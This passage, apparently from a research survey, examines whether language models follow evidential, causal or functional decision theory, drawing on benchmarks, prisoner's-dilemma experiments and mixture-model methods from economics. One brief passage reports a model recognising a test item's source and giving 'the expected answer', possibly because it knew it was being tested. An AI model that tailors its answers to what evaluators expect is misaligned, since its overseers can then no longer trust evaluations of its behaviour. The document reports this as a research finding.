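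*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* explains that an answer to an attitude question can agree with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. Only an answer that agrees with exactly one of the two theories is evidence for that theory over the other. The usual summary is the share of answers that match EDT. In effect, the prediction matrix for these questions has rows for CDT and EDT but not for FDT or UDT.

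### The link with capability

Oesterheld and his coauthors reported in 2024 that models with higher capability scores agreed with EDT more often. Anthropic found the same pattern when it tested Claude Opus 4.7, and again in its *System Card* (2026), a report on its tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with and without extra safeguards. In August 2026 the DTBench team calculated the strength of the relationship. In the table, *r* is the correlation between a model's capability score and its preference for EDT's answers over CDT's. It would be 1 if the points lay exactly on a rising line and 0 if there were no linear relationship.

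| Models | *r* | Variation in attitudes that capability accounts for (*r*²) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.97 | 94% |
| OpenAI | 0.55 | 30% |
| All developers | 0.80 | 64% |
| All except Anthropic | 0.78 | 61% |

The strong correlation between capability and attitudes in Anthropic's models doesn't show that capability is the cause, because release date predicts attitudes equally well among flagship models, also with a correlation of 0.97. Anything Anthropic changed steadily from one release to the next would produce the same pattern, including the training text and the way it shaped the models' character.

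A correlation could appear even if all models had the same attitude. Suppose every model prefers EDT's answer 80% of the time when it understands a question, and picks one of two answers at random when it does not. A model that understands 40% of the questions will agree with EDT on 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62% of them, while one that understands them all will agree on 80%.

The DTBench team tested this explanation by grouping capability and attitude questions about the same scenario. They fitted a logistic regression, which in simplified form is

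log[P(EDT answer) / P(CDT answer)] = *a* + *bL* + *cG*.

Here *L* is the model's score on the capability questions about that scenario, and *G* is its overall capability score. If only understanding the scenario mattered, *c* would be close to zero, because *G* would add nothing once the equation included *L*. The team found that *G* still helped to predict the answers.

That is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, but *L* is based on far fewer questions than *G*, so it measures understanding less precisely. If two models each answer two out of three questions about a scenario correctly, but one has an overall score of 95% and the other 55%, the first probably understands the scenario better. *G* could therefore predict attitudes even if only understanding mattered.

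### EDT or FDT?

According to a footnote in the Opus 4.7 card, the dataset does not cover theories such as FDT. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of that card, objects that the graph may therefore show a trend toward some other theory, measured with questions designed to separate EDT from CDT. It also relays Yudkowsky's suggestion to look for FDT's characteristic combination of answers, such as smoking in the smoking lesion problem and taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

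In the discussion below the review, a member of the DTBench team agreed with the main objection. EDT and FDT almost always give the same answer in this dataset, so the correlation is consistent with either theory. Yudkowsky's check would not help much here, because the dataset contains very few problems like the smoking lesion. Because of the tickle defence, it also does not assume that EDT recommends refraining in such problems. A few questions do distinguish ordinary EDT from updateless theories, including versions of Parfit's hitchhiker, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging.

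Cooper then went through the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT, and posted the result in the same discussion.

| Kind of question | Departures from EDT |
|---|---|
| EDT, updateless EDT and FDT all agree | 13 |
| Ordinary EDT differs from updateless EDT and FDT | 2 |
| EDT and FDT differ because the question names EDT | 1 |
| Unclear | 1 |
| Confounded by something besides decision theory | 16 |

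In one of the confounded questions, an assistant is helping Alice program an AI agent and notices that her program will make the agent behave more as CDT recommends and less as EDT recommends. The question is whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which counts as a CDT answer. But an EDT supporter might also answer "No" if she thought assistants had no duty to raise such matters. Cooper believes the published graph includes these confounded questions, which would make agreement with EDT look lower than it is.

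If Opus 4.7 followed FDT without mistakes, it would depart from EDT only where the two theories disagree. But 13 of its 17 other departures are on questions where the theories agree, so these count against FDT as much as against EDT. In an earlier single run, six of eight departures were on such questions. In one of those six, Opus agreed that Newcomb's problem shows it can be bad for you to be rational. People who take both boxes often say this to explain why those who take only one end up richer.

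For another of the 13, whether the answer counts as a departure from EDT depends on which version of EDT the scoring uses. The question was analogous to a version of the smoking lesion in which FDT, and EDT with the tickle defence, both recommend the equivalent of smoking. Opus chose the equivalent of refraining, which the scoring counts as a departure from EDT, although plain EDT would recommend it.

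Only the two departures in the second row favor FDT over EDT, and how strongly they do so depends on how often Opus gave EDT's answer to questions of that kind. If there were only two such questions, the departures would suggest an updateless theory, but if there were ten, two departures would be unsurprising from a model that followed EDT with a 20% error rate.

The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 contains stronger evidence that Mythos 5 follows FDT. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which the model explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their answer over CDT's. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it chose FDT's answer ten times. Its choices therefore matched FDT in 100 transcripts, EDT in at most 92 and CDT in ten.

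Those 12 cases warrant caution because Anthropic had no expert labels for FDT and relied on the model's own conclusion about what FDT recommends. The count would be the same if the model had first settled on an answer and then attributed it to FDT. The sample also leaves out every transcript in which Mythos 5 did not work through FDT.

A model may also give an answer it recalls from the literature, which makes its decision rule harder to identify. In the excerpt that Anthropic published, Mythos 5 faces the stock-trading version of XOR blackmail. It correctly works out what each theory recommends, then identifies the problem as one from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, notes that they favor refusing, and writes, "The expected answer: No." An FDT follower would refuse, but so would a model that gave whatever answer the problem's source endorsed. Anthropic says the model's awareness of being tested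 may also have been a factor.

When researchers ask models directly which decision theory they prefer, the models tend to choose FDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in 100 out of 100 answers. Fable often added that it favored this family of theories in general. When Kimi K2.6 rejected CDT, it mostly chose FDT or UDT rather than EDT. These answers are only opinions, but they make "capable models follow EDT" an odd summary of the evidence. DTBench supports the narrower claim that capable models usually prefer the answer EDT shares with FDT and UDT when CDT recommends something else.

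The DTBench team tentatively plans to add more questions on which EDT and UDT disagree, so that it can measure updatelessness separately. They think they are unlikely to add more questions on which FDT and updateless EDT disagree.

### Cooperation with a similar player

Kundu and colleagues tested models' choices in a prisoner's dilemma rather than their attitudes. They told each of nine models how similar the other player was to it, using scores from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten answers from each model at each score.

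| Model | Cooperation as the score rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Never to always, with a sharp switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Never to always, over several steps |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Never to always |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, rising slowly |

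GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, as CDT recommends. In the transcripts the researchers examined, it tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it could not influence, even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 fits neither theory. It went from seven cooperative answers out of ten to none as the other player became more similar, a drop too large to attribute to chance, and EDT gives no reason to stop cooperating as similarity rises.

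The six models that rose to full cooperation reached it at scores between 60% and 80%. EDT's threshold for cooperating depends on the payoffs. The reported averages imply that each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0, the game also has the threshold of one half that the researchers derive from their own model. These four payoffs are those of the "pay 1 to give 2" game in the previous section with a point added to each, so EDT has the same thresholds as in that game, 75% if a player who doesn't match does the opposite and 50% if that player always defects.

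The first score above 50% in the experiment was 60%, and the first above 75% was 80%. A sharp switch at either score therefore fits EDT under one of the two assumptions. A switch at 70% also fits if the chooser thinks the two kinds of mismatch are equally likely, because the threshold is then 67%. The results are consistent with EDT, but so could any other switch point in the observed range have been. The rates are also imprecise because each score has only ten answers. A model that cooperates ten times out of ten might have a true rate as low as 69%, based on the usual 95% confidence interval.

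With fixed payoffs, a model that simply cooperated whenever a similarity score was high would produce the same pattern. Kundu and colleagues also changed the payoffs, and report that the models adapted quite predictably, more so when they reasoned longer. This is the best evidence in the study that some models were weighing consequences.

The prediction came from the researchers' own model of behavior. The model starts with everyone playing the same strategy and assumes that if one player switches, the other makes the same switch with probability *b* and otherwise stays put. Starting from mutual defection, switching to cooperation earns an average of 2*b* points, compared with 1 for staying. Starting from mutual cooperation, switching to defection earns an average of *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 3 = 3 − 2*b*, compared with 2 for staying. Cooperation is therefore better in both cases when *b* is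 above one half. At *b* = 0 the model reduces to ordinary game theory, in which players switch alone, and at *b* = 1 every player moves together. The model did less well on the researchers' public-goods game, which has more than two players. It gives the same threshold of one half for that game, but similarity produced much less cooperation there.

### Cooperation without evidence

The control prompts described in the previous section show which models cooperated without evidence of similarity. When the prompt left similarity out, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. For those models, this rules out a general habit of cooperating and strong altruism toward players in general. But Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed and was unavailable. A charitable explanation is that the mention of a score led them to believe that the other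 player was probably similar, and EDT would recommend cooperating given that belief.

Such a belief is unreasonable if the score comes from die rolls. In a second experiment, Kundu and colleagues told five of the models which of ten tests had supposedly produced the score. These included expert-level exam questions, Newcomb-like problems, moral dilemmas, a survey of everyday interests, coin tosses and die rolls. The prompt encouraged the models to consider how relevant the source was, but the source made little difference. Shared interests induced nearly as much cooperation as shared answers to Newcomb-like problems, and Gemini and Claude responded even to random scores.

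Only DeepSeek and Gemma generally identified the random scores as uninformative, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when a random score reached 100%. The researchers compare this to a finding that people are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

Other changes that should not matter to an EDT chooser also affected cooperation. Some models cooperated significantly less when the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar, although a difference of 20% means the same as a similarity of 80%. When the prompt named a source for the score, Claude Haiku 4.5's strange peak disappeared, and its cooperation rose steadily with the score and was generally high from 60% upward.

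The players' choices also depended on how their similarity was estimated. On the expert-level exam, the models' answers agreed so little that players who received the calculated agreement rate almost always defected, earning an average of 1.02 points. When the models instead judged one another's similarity from their answers and explanations, they gave much higher scores, and the average payoff rose to 1.62. The models and the game were the same in both cases, so two researchers who each saw only one set of choices might draw quite different conclusions about which theory the players followed.

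The models' written reasoning helps narrow down their motive. Kundu and colleagues used another language model to check each transcript for 17 possible justifications. Maximizing one's own payoff was important for every model, while concern for the total payoff was mostly absent. Arguments that similar reasoners will choose alike became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of transcripts. If the transcripts fairly reflect how the models chose, most of the cooperation came from selfish calculation and little from altruism.

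DeepSeek and Gemma looked most like evidential reasoners in these tests, since they switched sharply and largely ignored noise. But the scores don't distinguish EDT from FDT, because an abstract similarity of 90% doesn't specify whether the match comes from shared reasoning.

### When wording changes the answer

Several informal tests have given models slightly different versions of Newcomb's problem. These tests use few prompts and control little about the conditions, so they are better evidence that a model's answer can change than of how often it does.

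In early 2026, *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* asked seven models for their "personal" answers to Newcomb's problem, and all seven took one box. It then asked whether they would change their minds if the opaque box could contain only $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both boxes, and Gemini 3 became much less confident.

EDT's recommendation depends on the amounts, so the models that did not switch were not necessarily more principled. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, taking one box is worth $1,001 × *p*, and taking both is worth $1,000 × *p* + $2,001 × (1 − *p*). Taking one box is better only if *p* exceeds 2001/2002, or about 99.95%. At 99% accuracy, taking one box is worth about $991 and taking both is worth about $1,010, so CDT, EDT and FDT would all recommend taking both.

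DeepSeek and Grok 4 each did this calculation and got about the same figures. DeepSeek then took both boxes, as all three theories recommend at that accuracy. Grok still took one, which matches a rule of taking one box in anything called Newcomb's problem. Claude Opus 4.5 also took one box, reasoning that a reliable predictor would still leave it with $1,001 instead of $1,000. That is right if "reliable" means nearly perfect. The altered question can therefore distinguish calculation from a fixed habit, but only if the prompt states the predictor's accuracy.

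The same test included the smoking lesion problem. Every model that answered chose to smoke, most of them very confidently. Qwen3-Max declined to answer because the question asked for a "personal" answer, although it had answered an earlier question with the same wording. The smoking question appeared in the same conversations as Newcomb's problem, so the models' earlier answers may have influenced the later ones.

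Mentioning expert opinion in a prompt can reverse a model's answer. In another informal test from 2026, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes under the default wording, but one box when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about its own position. Surveys of philosophers find more support for two boxes than for one (31% to 21% in one survey), though many choose neither, so Fable's default answer may have been a report of expert opinion. The same model shows almost perfect knowledge on DTBench of what the theories recommend, so a model can do well on that measure without making stable choices.

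Mentioning a community with the opposite view can have the opposite effect. LessWrong is an online forum where many users favor one-boxing and where much of the discussion of FDT and UDT has taken place. A version of Kimi K2.6 that researchers had trained on games against copies of itself called cooperating with a twin irrational in 18 of 20 answers. When they asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in that situation, it answered no all 20 times. The two questions are close to equivalent for anyone who knows what the forum's users recommend.

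### Where the tendency might come from

One proposed cause is the models' training data. In the discussion of an informal 2025 test, *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing*, a reader pointed out that some models called the predictor "Omega", a name common on LessWrong but not among academic philosophers. The test's author agreed, but was surprised that none of the models had mentioned FDT or its relatives. Models in 2026 mention them constantly. More LessWrong text in the training data could explain that change, and if Anthropic used more of it in each release, it could also explain why attitudes follow release dates so closely. Other developers' models might acquire the tendency by learning from Claude's outputs. These explanations are conjecture, since nobody has published a comparison of models trained with and without LessWrong text.

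A model might also defer, choosing the answer it expects its developer, the questioner or the relevant experts to approve of. Fable's reversal when told to ignore philosophers fits this explanation, as does Mythos 5's remark about the expected answer. But the two models would be deferring to different authorities, since most philosophers with a view take both boxes, while the paper that Mythos 5 cited defends FDT. A researcher therefore can't predict much from deference until she specifies whom the model defers to, which she could investigate by varying who seems to be asking.

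Better reasoning may also lead models away from CDT. Anthropic found that agreement with EDT rose when the same model reasoned for longer. Because the model was the same, differences in training text can't explain the increase. But longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to recall what it has read and to guess what the test is for. The DTBench team looked for a similar effect in recent models but found the data too noisy to conclude much.

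These causes can work together, and training can counteract them. Anthropic's card cites an argument that reinforcement learning may favor CDT because it rewards actions for what they cause. The experiment on Kimi showed that training against copies can have that effect. A model's answers to Newcomb-like questions may therefore reflect several influences of different strengths. If so, a single theory with a constant error rate would describe the answers poorly, even on questions where EDT and FDT disagree.

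## Sorting noisy choices into rules with mixture models

A chooser that makes mistakes will rarely match any rule perfectly, so a researcher must work out which rule its choices support and how strongly. Economists usually do this with a *mixture model*, a statistical model in which each subject follows one of several rules, with errors. The researcher estimates the share of subjects who follow each rule. The results depend on the list of rules and the assumptions about errors, and both are harder to defend for a language model than for student subjects.

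### From answers to probabilities

Suppose that a subject answers *t* items with two options each, and that *x* of her answers agree with rule *k*. If she departs from her rule with probability *e* on each item, independently, then the probability of her answers under rule *k*, or their *likelihood*, is

Lₖ = (1 − *e*)^*x* × *e*^(*t* − *x*).

Suppose two rules, A and B, give different answers on two of ten items. A subject gives A's answer on both of those items and goes against both rules on one of the other eight, so she agrees with A on nine items and with B on seven. At *e* = 0.1, the likelihood of her answers is 0.9⁹ × 0.1 = 0.0387 under A and 0.9⁷ × 0.1³ = 0.00048 under B, which favors A by 81 to 1. The eight items on which the rules agree contribute the same factor to both likelihoods, so they cancel and leave a ratio of 0.9²/0.1² = 81. If she had given A's answer on one of the two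 remaining items and B's on the other, the ratio would be 1 to 1, however she answered the other eight.

The shared items still matter indirectly because they help the researcher estimate the error rate. If the subject had gone against both rules on three of the eight shared items, an error rate of 30% would be more plausible than 10%. At that rate, the same two answers would favor A by only 0.7²/0.3², or about 5 to 1.

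Let πₖ be the share of the population that follows rule *k*. The researcher does not know which rule subject *i* follows, so the probability of that subject's answers is a weighted average over the rules:

Lᵢ = Σₖ πₖ Lᵢₖ.

Multiplying these averages over all subjects gives the mixture likelihood, and the researcher looks for the shares and the error rate that make it as large as possible. The probability that subject *i* follows rule *k*, given her answers, is then

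P(*k* | answers of *i*) = πₖLᵢₖ / Σⱼ πⱼLᵢⱼ.

A likelihood ratio of 81 to 1 in favor of rule A makes A 99% probable if the two rules are equally common, but only 81% probable if 5% of the population follows A.

### Estimating the shares

The usual method is the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between classifying the subjects and updating the shares. Suppose 100 people answer the ten items. On the two discriminating items, 60 side with A twice, 20 side with A once and 20 side with B twice. We hold the error rate at 10% to keep the example short.

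1. Start with a guess, such as half the population following each rule.
2. Calculate each person's probability of following A. It is 99% for those who sided with A twice, 50% for those who split and 1% for the rest.
3. Average these probabilities over all 100 people. The result, 70%, is the new estimate of A's share.
4. Repeat the last two steps with the new share. The estimate rises to 74%, then 75%, and settles at 76%.

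In a full analysis, the researcher would also update the error rate in each round, weighting each departure from a rule by the probability that the person follows that rule. The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is better than those near it and not the best overall, so researchers run it from several starting points.

### Are people Bayesian?

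El-Gamal and Grether (1995), in *Are People Bayesian?*, used a similar procedure to find out how people combine prior probabilities with evidence. They put six balls in each of two bingo cages. Four balls in cage A and three in cage B were marked N. The experimenters picked a cage at random, with a known probability of 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 that it was A. They then drew six balls from it, returning each ball before the next draw, and asked students which cage they thought it was. The 257 students, from four colleges in California, each made 14 to 21 of these guesses.

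The 21 combinations of prior probability and number of N's allow more than two million possible rules. The candidate set included only the 512 rules that choose A when the number of N's passes a cutoff, with one cutoff for each prior. Three of these rules dominated the results.

| Rule | N's needed to choose A (prior 1/3) | (prior 1/2) | (prior 2/3) | Students assigned | Share in mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
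| Bayes's rule | 5 | 4 | 3 | 47% | 54% |
| Representativeness: ignore the prior | 4 | 4 | 4 | 36% | 34% |
| Conservatism: overweight the prior | 6 | 4 | 2 | 17% | 12% |

The two sets of shares differ because El-Gamal and Grether's main method assigned each student entirely to the rule she broke least often. This is faster than EM, but it slightly underestimates the error rate because it counts each student's errors against the rule that gives her the fewest. In their simulations, with roughly as many answers per student as in the experiment, the method misclassified about 15% of Bayesians.

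This is not surprising, because few answers separated the rules. Bayes's rule and representativeness disagree in only two of the 21 situations: four N's with a prior of 1/3, and three N's with a prior of 2/3. By the published totals, these two situations account for 1,025 of the 4,520 answers, or about four per student. Only about two answers per student separate Bayes's rule from conservatism.

### When mistakes fall on the discriminating items

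El-Gamal and Grether assumed that students were equally likely to err in every situation. Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, object that we should expect people to guess rarely when the evidence is clear and often when it is close. This affects the classification because the evidence is close in both of the situations where Bayes's rule and representativeness predict different choices. The probability of cage A under Bayes's rule is 41% in one and 58% in the other.

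In the ten-item example, suppose that subjects err 10% of the time on the shared items but 40% of the time on the two discriminating ones, because those are harder. Two answers matching A then favor A by 0.6²/0.4², or 2.25 to 1, instead of the 81 to 1 implied by a 10% error rate. A researcher who estimated a single error rate, mostly from the easy items, would greatly overstate the evidence.

Mu and colleagues fitted a model in which subjects put different weights on the prior and the evidence, and err more often when the two nearly balance. Among 221 of the California students, it classified 21% as noisy Bayesians, 50% as overweighting the evidence and 29% as overweighting the prior. Bayes's rule, the most common rule in the earlier analysis, was now the least common. Part of the change comes from the definitions, since a student who overweights the evidence slightly can still have exactly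 the Bayesian cutoffs. But both analyses used data from the same experiment, so the shares also depend on how the researcher models mistakes.

The same researchers also gave tasks of this kind to several versions of ChatGPT and read the explanations. GPT-3.5 often ignored the prior, while GPT-4 generally used Bayes's rule but made mistakes in the algebra. Ignoring the prior means following a different rule rather than making an error in applying Bayes's rule, but both can lead to the wrong cage.

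### Types of player in games

Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson applied classification to strategic reasoning in two papers, *Experimental Evidence on Players' Models of Other Players* (1994) and *On Players' Models of Other Players* (1995). They had people play small games with payoff tables and found that level-k reasoning could account for much of the players' behavior. However, with only a few actions per game, players at different levels often choose the same action, and a random choice is fairly likely to match any given rule.

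Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford largely avoided this in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games* (2006). Two players each guess a number within a given range, and each earns more the closer her guess is to her own target times the other's guess. In one game, a player can guess from 100 to 500 and has a target of 0.7, while her opponent can guess from 100 to 900 and has a target of 0.5. A level-1 player expects her opponent to guess at random, with an average of 500, so she guesses 350. A level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent, who would guess 150 (half of 300, the midpoint of her own range), so she guesses 105. The equilibrium guess is 100. Someone who picks a whole number at random has only a 1 in 401 chance of hitting a particular one of these guesses.

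The 88 subjects each played 16 such games without learning what their opponents had done. About half matched one rule's guess exactly in at least seven games, which would almost never happen by chance. Of these subjects, about 46% were level-1 and 28% level-2, and most of the rest followed the equilibrium. The other half were much harder to classify, and the types assigned to them depended far more on the statistical model.

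### How many rules?

Adding a rule to a mixture can never make the best fit worse, and with as many rules as subjects, each subject could have her own. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty for complexity. El-Gamal and Grether chose the number of rules, *k*, that maximizes

log L − 3*k* log 8 − *k* log 2 − *n* log *k*,

where *n* is the number of subjects and L is the likelihood with each subject assigned to her best rule. The term 3*k* log 8 reflects the 512 possible rules, and *n* log *k* reflects the number of ways to divide the subjects among *k* rules. For all 257 students, going from one rule to two improved the log-likelihood by about 280 and added 185 to the penalty. Adding conservatism improved it by another 98 but added 111, so the criterion selected only Bayes's rule and representativeness.

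A more common choice is the Bayesian information criterion, −2 log L + *g* log *N*, where *g* is the number of free parameters and *N* the number of subjects. Lower values are better. Kline used it to reanalyze Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data with a model in which one person can use different rules in different games. The criterion was 11,404.6 for four types of subject, 11,385.1 for five and 11,386.6 for six. Five types had the lowest value, but the difference of 1.5 from six is too small to put much confidence in that number of types.

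No type in Kline's estimates used a single rule. The type closest to a level-1 player, which made up 20% of subjects, chose the level-1 guess 70% of the time. The largest type, which made up 44%, picked at random from the whole range about half the time. Kline cautions that people could also appear to mix rules if they learned during the experiment or if some games were harder than others.

### When data can reveal the mixture

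If two rules lead to the same choice on every item, the data determine only their combined share. A population with 30% following the first rule and 20% following the second would give the same answers as one with 50% following the first and none following the second. The set of items must therefore include, for every pair of rules, at least one item on which they lead to different choices.

This is not enough if individuals may mix rules. Suppose half the choices in a game fit the equilibrium and half fit level-1 reasoning. The population could consist of two equal groups who each stick to one rule, or of people who all pick a rule by a mental coin toss. The researcher cannot tell these populations apart using data from that one game, however many people play, and needs to see what the same person does in other games.

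Even two games may be too few, as one of Kline's examples shows. In that example, people make a new choice between the equilibrium and level-1 rules in each game.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller group | 16% of people, who use the equilibrium rule 65% of the time | 30% of people, who use it 30% of the time |
| Larger group | 84% of people, who use it 40% of the time | 70% of people, who use it 50% of the time |
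| Equilibrium in both of two games | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Equilibrium in one of two games | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Equilibrium in all of three games | 9.77% | 9.56% |

A third game separates the two populations. Kline proves more generally that, under some technical conditions, observing each person in 2R − 1 games that separate the rules well is enough for a population with at most R types. In practice, though, a researcher would need more than ten thousand people to reliably detect the difference between 9.77% and 9.56%.

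### Rules that are not on the list

The main weakness of a mixture model is that the probabilities it assigns to the listed rules always add up to 100%, so one rule will usually look the most likely even if the subject follows none of them. In the ten-item example, a subject who answers at random has a 25% chance of siding with A twice and a 25% chance of siding with B twice. At an assumed error rate of 10%, the model would therefore give odds of 81 to 1 for one rule over the other for half of all random choosers.

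Adding "answers at random" to the candidate set identifies many of these cases. Suppose someone sides with A twice but goes against both rules on four of the eight shared items. Her answers are 18 times as probable under random choice as under A. The shared items no longer cancel, because random choice does not predict the same answers on them as A and B do.

A random rule won't catch a subject who consistently follows an unlisted rule, but checking the subject's assigned rule against new items may. *Who is Strategic?* (Fragiadakis, Knoepfle and Niederle, 2016) reports that Stahl and Wilson (1995) classified subjects on some of the games, then checked whether the remaining games supported the same type. Stahl and Wilson counted 35 of 48 subjects as stable, but a subject needed only a 15% probability of still having the original type, which Fragiadakis and colleagues suggest is too lenient.

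Costa-Gomes and Crawford looked for missing rules by treating each subject's guesses as an extra type. Each of these types fits its own subject perfectly by construction, so that fit is not evidence of a rule. But if one subject's guesses also predict another's better than any listed rule does, the two may share a rule that the researchers have not thought of. The test can find a missing rule without anyone specifying it in advance, provided that at least two subjects follow it.

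### Who is strategic?

Fragiadakis and colleagues developed a test that works even for a rule only one person uses. They had Stanford students play 20 guessing games like Costa-Gomes and Crawford's, and classified a student if at least eight guesses matched one of six known types. Of the 150 students, 45 (30%) met this threshold.

In a surprise second phase, one group of students had to reproduce their earlier guesses. Anyone who had followed a definite rule could work them out again, whatever the rule was. Another group played the opposite role in each game against a computer that repeated their earlier guesses, which they weren't shown. To do well, a student had to reconstruct her guess and find the best response to it. The researchers counted her as successful if she did this in at least eight of the 20 games.

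| Task in second phase | Classified students who succeeded | Unclassified students who succeeded | Successful students whom known types had captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce earlier guesses | 13 of 18 | 18 of 45 | 13 of 31 (42%) |
| Best-respond to earlier guesses | 21 of 26 | 10 of 50 | 21 of 31 (68%) |

The known types therefore fit about two thirds of the students who could reason strategically about their own play, but fewer than half of those who merely had a rule they could repeat. The unclassified students were much worse at best-responding to their own play than at reproducing it, which suggests that many of the missing types are rules of thumb that ignore the opponent. One student multiplied the middle of her own range by her own target in 19 of the 20 games.

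Controls excluded two simpler explanations. Students in a separate group, who had guessed without a system, could reproduce an average of only 3.9 out of 20 guesses, and none reached eight. When students could see the guess they had to respond to, they almost always found the best response.

The researchers then compared students with one another, as Costa-Gomes and Crawford had done. Among the 28 unclassified students who succeeded in the second phase, 18 resembled nobody else, and the rest were mostly idiosyncratic too. Many rules were therefore missing, but none could explain nearly as many students as level-k reasoning did. However, the test covers only fixed rules, so someone who deliberately randomized would fail it.

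A language model could pass the reproduction task without following a general rule, because at low temperature it tends to repeat its answer to the same prompt. Asking it to best-respond to its own earlier choices would be more informative. A researcher could tell the model, in a new conversation, that its opponent is the same model answering the original prompt. To succeed, the model would have to work out what it had chosen without seeing the earlier conversation.

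### What counts as a subject

In a human experiment, the shares describe a population of people. With language models, what they describe depends on the unit of analysis.

| Unit | What a 70% share for rule A means | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 70% of models follow A | Many models, each answering many items |
| Prompt | One model follows A under 70% of wordings or assigned roles | Many prompts, each used with many items |
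| Sampled response | One model follows A in 70% of its draws | Several items within each draw |

If the unit is the model, a study of six or nine models provides very little information about the share of models that follow each rule, especially since models from one developer may have similar training. If the unit is the sampled response, and each response answers a single item, the data are like those from many people playing one game each, so the researcher can't tell whether the model keeps one rule for a whole conversation or selects a rule again for each item.

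Asking two items in the same conversation would help show whether the model settles on one rule per conversation or picks afresh for each item. Suppose it sides with A half the time on each item. If it settles on one rule, it will side with A on both items in half the conversations and on neither in the other half. If it picks afresh, it will side with A on exactly one item in half the conversations. But the first answer is in the model's context when it gives the second, so consistent answers might come from the model imitating itself.

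A model that mixes rules affects users differently from a population of models that each follow one rule. If 70% of models always follow rule A, a user who picks one of those models will always get A's choices. If a single model follows A in 70% of its draws and rule B in the rest, every user will sometimes get B's choices. Kline's framework counts a subject who plays the same game repeatedly as one type, however much her choices vary.

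Treating repeated draws as independent also inflates the likelihood ratio. If a researcher asks each of the two discriminating items ten times and gets A's answer all 20 times, the ratio appears to be 9²⁰, or about 12 quintillion to 1. But if the model makes the same mistakes in every draw, the actual ratio is still 81 to 1.

Repetition helps check the error model, though. Suppose a model answers each of ten items 20 times, and departs from its best-fitting rule all 20 times on one item and never on the other nine. Its overall error rate is 10%, but a constant 10% rate would produce about two departures on each item. The pattern suggests a fixed misunderstanding or a rule missing from the list.

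Variation from temperature can also look like a mixture. In one guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, trying to come closest to two thirds of the average. Starting from 50, a level-1 player guesses 33 and a level-2 player guesses 22, so a population with both types produces two clusters. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, hypothesizes that a higher temperature only spreads a model's guesses around one level. After testing 360 combinations of settings on Qwen 2.5, a family of small open-weight models, Teo concludes that the settings can partly reproduce the spread of human choices, but not the strategic process behind it. This may not hold for models that reason at length, since they could stop at different depths in different draws.

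### Fitting levels to language models

*CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) fitted level-k mixtures to the choices of six language models, most of them released in 2024. The models played each other for 30 rounds in each of 15 games with payoff tables. Four games were classics such as the prisoner's dilemma, and 11 were randomly generated. The paper estimated how much weight each model's choices put on levels 0 to 3, with a separate error rate for each level above 0. In a second version, players respond to a blend of all lower levels, and the weights follow a Poisson distribution. The table shows the average level when models received no record of earlier rounds.

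| Model | Level-k version | Poisson version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.05 | 1.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-max | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Llama has the highest average level in one version but is far behind GPT-4o and Gemini in the other, even though both versions use the same choices. The averages therefore depend heavily on the statistical model.

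Random choice (level 0) and errors at higher levels can explain the same choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so levels 1, 2 and 3 all defect. If a model defects 80% of the time, it could be choosing at random in 40% of rounds and defecting in the rest. Or it could always be at level 1 or above and make mistakes 20% of the time. Both explanations match the 80% rate exactly, but they imply very different average levels. Only games with other structures can help to separate them.

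The candidate set is also limited to rules in the hierarchy. A model that cooperates because it values the other player's payoff can therefore appear only as a random chooser or as one that makes many mistakes. The same is true of a model that cooperates because it expects a similar player to cooperate too, as several did in Kundu and colleagues' experiment.

Liu and colleagues' basic prompt contained no information about the opponent, so a model had no way to adjust to different opponents. They cite the stability of each model's level across opponents as evidence that their method is robust, but in that condition stability shows only that the model gave similar answers to the same question.

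When the prompt included a record of earlier rounds, the estimated level rose for all six models in both versions. The researchers interpret this as better strategic reasoning, but their likelihood still treats the rounds as independent, although each choice could now depend on earlier ones. The list also leaves out strategies that respond to the past, such as tit-for-tat, which the strategy frequency estimation method (SFEM) for repeated games includes. A model that repeated whatever had earned it the most points would often choose a best response, which would be classified in the mixture as a higher level of reasoning.

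## Inferring strategies from repeated games

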